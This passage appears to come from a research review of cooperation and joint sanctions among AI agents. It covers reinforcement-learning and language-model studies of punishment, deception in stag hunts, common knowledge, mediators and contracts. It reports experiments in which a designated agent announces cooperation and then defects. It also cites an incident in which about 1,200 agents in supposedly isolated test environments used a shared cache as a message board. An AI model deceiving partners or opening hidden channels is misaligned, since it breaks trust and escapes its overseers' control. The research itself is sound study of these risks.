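- In the snowdrift game, one of four agents pays 4 points to clear a pile of snow, and all four gain 6.
- In the stag hunt, at least two of four agents must cooperate to catch a stag worth 10 points, but any agent can catch a hare worth 1 alone.
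- In the foraging game, some of the 12 agents can take forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of the other berries from 3 points to 1.

The table shows the group's total reward, averaged over five runs.

| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| With an untrained detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 61 |
| Without adjusting how often to punish | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |

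The detector matters because agents that punish without a way to identify what to punish do very badly. However, its standard is self-interested. This would work for overuse of the data service, which slows down every other agent, but it would also treat lawfully winning a customer from a competitor as a violation.

Tang and colleagues compared their method with several others, including one called CNM that also rewards agents for punishing in line with the group. In the Coin Game, both CNM agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. The reward for agreement allows this because an agent that punishes everything agrees perfectly with a group that does the same. Punishing in line with others is useful only if the others started from a sensible pattern.

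The last row of the table hardly differs from the first because agents trained together soon stop defecting, which leaves little to punish. The adjustment matters against opponents that don't respond to punishment. An agent lowers its probability of punishing by the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defections, so if punishment failed in four periods out of five, the agent punishes only 20% of the time. This saves money against opponents programmed to always defect, but it also lets an offender willing to hold out outlast its punishers. The opponents that could learn gave in instead.

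### Joint sanctions by design

Tang and colleagues also tested a public goods game in which agents can sanction jointly. Five agents each decide whether to contribute 1 unit to a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so an agent gains 0.4 by not contributing. Each of the other four can fine an agent that doesn't contribute. Two fines are enough to deter it if each is 0.3, but three are needed if each is 0.2.

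All the agents learned to contribute when the fine was 0.3 or more, even when imposing it cost the punisher up to 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they all learned to contribute only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. A formula decides when these agents punish, and they learn only whether to contribute. Agents that could choose whether to punish would be unlikely to pay 1.4 to take 0.3 from another agent. These agents don't need to predict what the others will do, as Morris and Shin pointed out about agents that reliably follow rules.

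*A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the boycott of agent 7. Ten agents share a resource that grows back unless they overharvest it. One detector examines how much each agent has taken and reports the same violators to all of them. Compliant agents learn from a modified reward that falls when the flagged agents do well, so they learn to obstruct those agents. Eight of the ten agents always comply, and the boycott makes compliance an equilibrium for the other two.

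This boycott avoids both difficulties facing the ten agents on the data service. Everyone receives the same verdict, so the agents don't disagree about who is guilty, and training disposes the eight compliant agents to harm offenders. None of these experiments lets agents with private evidence learn whether to join a sanction that fails and leaves them worse off if too few others take part.

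## Language-model agents that must coordinate or punish

A language-model agent can read a norm and a log of behaviour without being trained for the game in question. To take part in a joint sanction, it also has to work out which agent broke the norm and predict whether enough other agents will act with it. The language-model experiments in earlier sections hardly tested whether agents can make that prediction, because a donor in ALIGN could refuse help alone, and a platform removed the offenders in Ye and Steinhardt's environments.

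### Predicting a partner without messages

People who cannot talk to each other often coordinate on an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions in which a player succeeds by choosing the same answer as an unseen partner. The questions came from earlier experiments with about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

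The main comparison covered seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When told to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where some obvious answers depended on culture. They caught up when prompted to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option on a shuffled list, so two copies following the same rule could give different answers.

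Coordination is harder when no choice stands out and a wrong guess is penalized. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a two-player game. The first player sees a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch a light on or off for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points. Using the light is better only if the second player will interpret it correctly with probability more than 0.75, and the two have never agreed on what it means.

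Models of the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro generation often used the light anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that any meaning was arbitrary, then turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated "on" as the natural signal for a dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall.

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions, and the agents consistently removed the wall. But the instruction can also make agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have developed a convention as they played. In a joint sanction, the safe option is to do nothing, so the instruction might stop agents from enforcing anything.

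### What copies of a model share

If agents 2 and 5 ran on the same model, each might predict the other's action from what it would do itself. This sometimes works. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself in the light game because it always used the same convention. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested seven models on 300 word pairs, where one instance used ordinary language to steer another towards a target word. Two different models did consistently worse together than two instances of the same model. Aharon and colleagues also found more agreement within model families.

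But models may overestimate how predictable they are. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. A copy could have predicted that choice perfectly and still learned nothing from the light about which animal it was. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with copies of itself, had high failure rates in seven of nine coordination games.

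Being similar also doesn't let one agent work out a fact that only the other has. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a sum or product. Each needed a number that only the other could calculate. Nobody told them that other agents existed, but they could save notes in a shared store. Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another. With private stores, they did so in 0 of 50 runs in both implementations.

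The same limit applies to agents 2 and 5. Because agent 2 is a copy of agent 5, it may know exactly what agent 5 would do after seeing agent 7's overuse, but it still does not know whether agent 5 saw the overuse. The electronic mail game has the same difficulty, and sharing a model does not remove it.

A shared store helps only if agents look at it at the right time. The standard prompt included the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". With GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's entry in each of the 50 runs. Without that instruction, this happened in only 1 of 50 runs.

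Designers may also wrongly assume that agents' observations are private. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared software cache as a message board.

Copies of the same model may make the same mistake. Suppose five agents read the same log, each mistakes innocent behavior for a violation 10% of the time, and three accusations trigger a sanction. If their errors are independent, they punish an innocent agent 0.9% of the time. If they all make the same errors, that rises to 10%. Using different models makes shared errors less likely, but it also makes the agents harder for one another to predict.

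### Newer models that write their strategies as code

The poor results across different models may already be out of date. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write a program that would play a cooperative game with an unknown partner. A model could test its program only against itself. Each model did this six times, with differently worded prompts and no access to its earlier work. The researchers then paired the programs.

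In one kitchen game, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 154 with the partner they had trained with and −55 with an independently trained one. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with themselves and 137 with independently written ones. Programs by models from different families also coordinated, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Weaker models' programs coordinated less well.

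Better models are only part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 in the light game, where it had to choose each move directly. Yet the programs it wrote coordinated better with independent partners than any of the trained agents did in all six standard kitchen layouts. Hayler and colleagues had also tested programs, but their models wrote them in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues found that consistently good results required repeated testing and revision. An agent that has to decide within seconds whether to join a boycott may not have time for that, though its owner could have it write and test a sanctioning rule in advance.

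Written conventions also helped in the card game Hanabi. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored an average of 14.9 when paired with a bot that follows human players' conventions. When the model was given a description of those conventions, the average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 the bot scores when paired with itself. Models can therefore turn a written agreement into compatible behaviour, which is encouraging for groups that publish their norms and sanctions. But these games reward all players equally, so no player gains by leaving the work to others or deceiving a partner.

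### Partners that fail or deceive

Joint sanctions resemble a stag hunt, a game in which hunting a hare is safe and hunting a stag yields more, but only if enough players join in. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, used seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with all agents in a group running on the same model. In their main setting, hunting the stag yields 4 if at least three of five agents do so and 0 otherwise, while hunting a hare always yields 2. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance that two or more of the other four agents will join in. If they choose independently, each must join in with a probability of at least about 0.39.

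The agents chose in turn and read a shared record of everyone's moves. A simulator secretly reversed the choices of one to four agents. If a reversed agent chose the stag, the record showed a hare and the game counted it as one. With one agent reversed, the group caught the stag 97% of the time, and with four reversed, only 12%. But the agents' original choices would have been enough to catch it 78% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that the reversals themselves caused most of the fall, because if all five agents choose the stag and the simulator reverses three, only two hunters remain.

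The experiment is closer to a test of unreliable partners than of unreliable observation. The record of each agent's actions was accurate, and only the original choices were hidden. The agents also had little time to adapt, since games lasted at most four rounds.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) studied deliberate deception. Four different models played five rounds of a stag hunt. Hunting stag gave each agent a payoff of 10 only if all four did so, while hunting hare gave a payoff of 3. Every agent broadcast one word before each round and could see the full history of messages and actions. The first group consisted of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and later groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

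In 20 games without a deceiver, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. In another 20, one agent always announced "stag" but hunted a hare, which made success impossible. The share of the other agents who hunted the stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second, and was still 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek gave up on the stag permanently after the first betrayal in all 32 cases where they were not the deceiver. Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. The agents that persisted had the same evidence of deception as the others but did not respond to it sensibly.

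El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types, but GPT-4o's behaviour changed with the group. It gave up permanently in all 27 cases across two groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 across groups of five and six. So knowing which model a partner runs on may not be enough to predict whether it will keep supporting a joint action.

### Knowing that something is hidden

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see, but without a deceiver. In a ring of four, each agent saw messages from its two neighbours but not from the agent opposite. Chwe's model of a revolt includes the same square network, where nobody acts because nobody can be sure what their neighbours know.

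| Messages that each agent saw | Agents knew about the limits | Agents were not told |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' messages (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's, except for the central agent itself (star) | 0% | 80% |

The figures show how often all four agents hunted the stag, over 20 games of five rounds each. Agents that knew they were missing a message in the ring behaved as Chwe's model predicts. Agents that received the same messages but did not know one was missing cooperated perfectly. El Mir and colleagues infer that knowing information was hidden, rather than lacking it, prevented cooperation.

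The comparison is flawed because the prompts in the last column also left out the number of players. This omission could explain why cooperation rose from 70% to 100% even when nobody missed a message, and it could have kept agents in the ring from realizing that a fourth player existed. A cleaner test would state the number of players in both prompts.

The result still bears on premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that assurance requires common knowledge of the violation. These agents did not need common knowledge to act together, but some acted as though they needed it once they knew it was missing. With these payoffs, hunting the stag is worthwhile if an agent thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the other three will join in. Agents in the ring that knew about the limits averaged 2.4 points a round, less than the 3 they could have earned by always hunting a hare.

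Song and colleagues have proposed a more direct test in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Language-model agents would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and unlock a door simultaneously. The researchers would count the agents as having approximate common knowledge of the colour if three conditions held:

- Their beliefs about the colour, and about one another's beliefs, agree.
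- They acknowledge one another's knowledge, for example by writing "I know that you know".
- Nobody changes its belief for at least three turns.

In the experiment Song and colleagues propose, one group of agents would chat freely, another would state its own beliefs, and a third would also state what the others believe. They expect the third group to do best but have published no results. All the agents would read the same transcript, so the experiment would mostly test whether they can recognize information that is already public. The conditions also cover only a few levels of belief, which Morris's examples show may not be enough for common p-belief. Song and colleagues plan to study unreliable messages later, which would be more relevant to private monitoring.

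### Choosing whom to punish

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four agents. In the version with punishment, agents saw all the contributions and could then anonymously pay 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. Teo used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all small by current standards, and ran 24 groups for each combination of settings.

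| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Link between contributing more and being punished more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised the final contribution from about 3 tokens to 15. Among the language-model agents, it slightly lowered contributions at every model size. The last column gives a regression slope, which is positive when higher contributors received more punishment. Three of the six models punished the wrong agents in this sense, while the largest tended to punish low contributors.

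Teo considers the targeting result unstable and in need of replication. At 7 billion parameters, for example, the slope was −0.54 in the first round but positive over the whole game. The program that processed the models' answers also recorded any it could not parse as no punishment.

Two features of the experiment help explain why punishment failed. The prompt never said how much an agent ought to contribute, so the agents could see every contribution but had no stated norm to judge it by. The models also barely adjusted their play from round to round, and punishment cannot deter an agent that does not react to it, even if the others punish the right one. People's contributions usually fall over time in this game without punishment, while the models' stayed flat or rose.

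Milder sanctions had little effect in *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026). Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a similar game in groups of four, with ten runs per condition, using GPT-4o-mini and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents saw what everyone in their own group contributed and rated one another, and the ratings affected who played with whom. Low contributors received worse ratings and had fewer chances to form new groups. But this had an estimated effect of only 0.07 on their next contribution, which was not clearly different from zero. Group discussion had an additional effect of 0.39.

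Asking agents in private what others typically contribute and what they ought to contribute raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10 with all four models. The agents' answers also became more alike over time, though they agreed more about what others did than about what was right. Muralidharan and colleagues did not treat these answers as evidence that the agents had beliefs about one another's beliefs. The agents may have come to share a norm without knowing that they shared it.

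Violations are harder to observe in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Agents harvest a shared resource that grows back, without being told how their actions affect their payoffs. Each round, every agent proposes a norm in words, the group votes, and everyone receives the winning text. But an agent deciding whom to punish sees only a short summary of what a few randomly chosen peers did. The norm is therefore public, but knowledge of violations is scattered among the agents, as in the shared-service case.

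In a simpler version with rule-based agents, each of ten agents picks one other at random to inspect. Even if everyone inspects and punishes whenever possible, a violator escapes punishment in about 35% of rounds. That rises to about 78% if agents inspect half the time and punish half the violations they find. Cooperation can persist despite these escapes if the penalty is large enough, and it declined in these simulations after Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off.

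In one study of language-model agents, punishment and learning from successful peers could produce cooperation, but models differed systematically in how well they sustained it. The study varied how plentiful the resource was and how selfish the agents were at the start, but not how much they could see, so it does not measure the effect of private observation. Each agent also punished on its own, which reduced its own payoff but did not require others to join in.

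### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared punishment through future play with two other ways of supporting cooperation. They tested six models, including Gemini 3 models, in every possible pairing or grouping across four social dilemmas. In the unmodified games, which the agents played once, all the models defected. The researchers then tried four changes:

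- **Repetition:** the same agents meet again and remember what everyone did.
- **Reputation:** partners change, but agents can see a partner's past interactions.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a third party choose for them, by a rule that everyone knows.
- **Contracts:** agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation, while cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners varied. The study's prisoner's dilemma shows why contracts and mediation are so effective. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to its partner, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does. A mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player that delegates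 alone. Delegating is never worse than defecting, so neither player has to predict what the other will do.

A mediator could in principle solve the two-key problem, although Tewolde and colleagues did not test this. It would withdraw both keys only if agents 2 and 5 both authorized it, so neither could act alone. If the agents have the private detectors that catch 80% of violations, and each gains 2 by expelling a guilty agent 7 and loses 3 by expelling an innocent one, then it is an equilibrium for each to authorize the mediator exactly when its own alarm sounds. The mediator would expel agent 7 after 640 of 1,000 violations and in about 23 of 9,000 rounds without a violation. Without the mediator, self-interested agents with these detectors never sanctioned.

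Each agent would need to know the mediator's rule in advance, but not what the other agent had seen. A lost authorization would prevent a sanction without exposing anyone to retaliation. The system would be somewhat less decentralized, since the group has to trust a third party with both keys.

### Visibility and the age of the models

The studies above differ in what they hid from the agents and in what the agents could do about one another's behaviour.

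| Study | What agents saw | Hidden from them | Response they could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayler and colleagues, light game | Their own observation or a signal | The partner's observation or interpretation | None |
| Abrahamsson and colleagues | Their own task and the store | The partner's number, if the store was private | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | A few peers' recent actions | Most other actions | Individual punishment |
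| El Mir and colleagues | All past actions | Some messages in the ring and star | Ending cooperation |
| Liu and colleagues | All recorded actions so far | Original choices | Ending cooperation |
| Teo | All contributions | Who had punished them | Individual punishment |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Contributions in their own group | Other groups' contributions | Ratings and choice of partners |
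| Tewolde and colleagues | Accurate histories, where games were repeated | Nothing about past play under repetition | Defection, contracts or delegation |

Only Gupta and colleagues combined punishment with a partial view of violations. None of the studies gave agents both noisy private evidence and a sanction that needed a quorum.

Results on small models do not apply straightforwardly to the models of late 2026. Teo's models kept contributing even when told that the current round was the last. By contrast, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and, according to Teo, found that frontier models defected in the last round. Cooperation rates in that comparison differed up to 48-fold between models, so even results on one strong model may be weak evidence about another.

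A current model would probably identify the low contributor more reliably than Teo's did, but it might not pay to punish that agent. In a ten-round game, a self-interested agent gains nothing by punishing in the tenth round. If everyone expects that, punishing in the ninth gains nothing either, and so on back to the first. Small models did not reason this way. A stronger model that did would stop punishing altogether, not just stop punishing the wrong agents, unless the game had no known end or a contract rewarded it for enforcing the norm.
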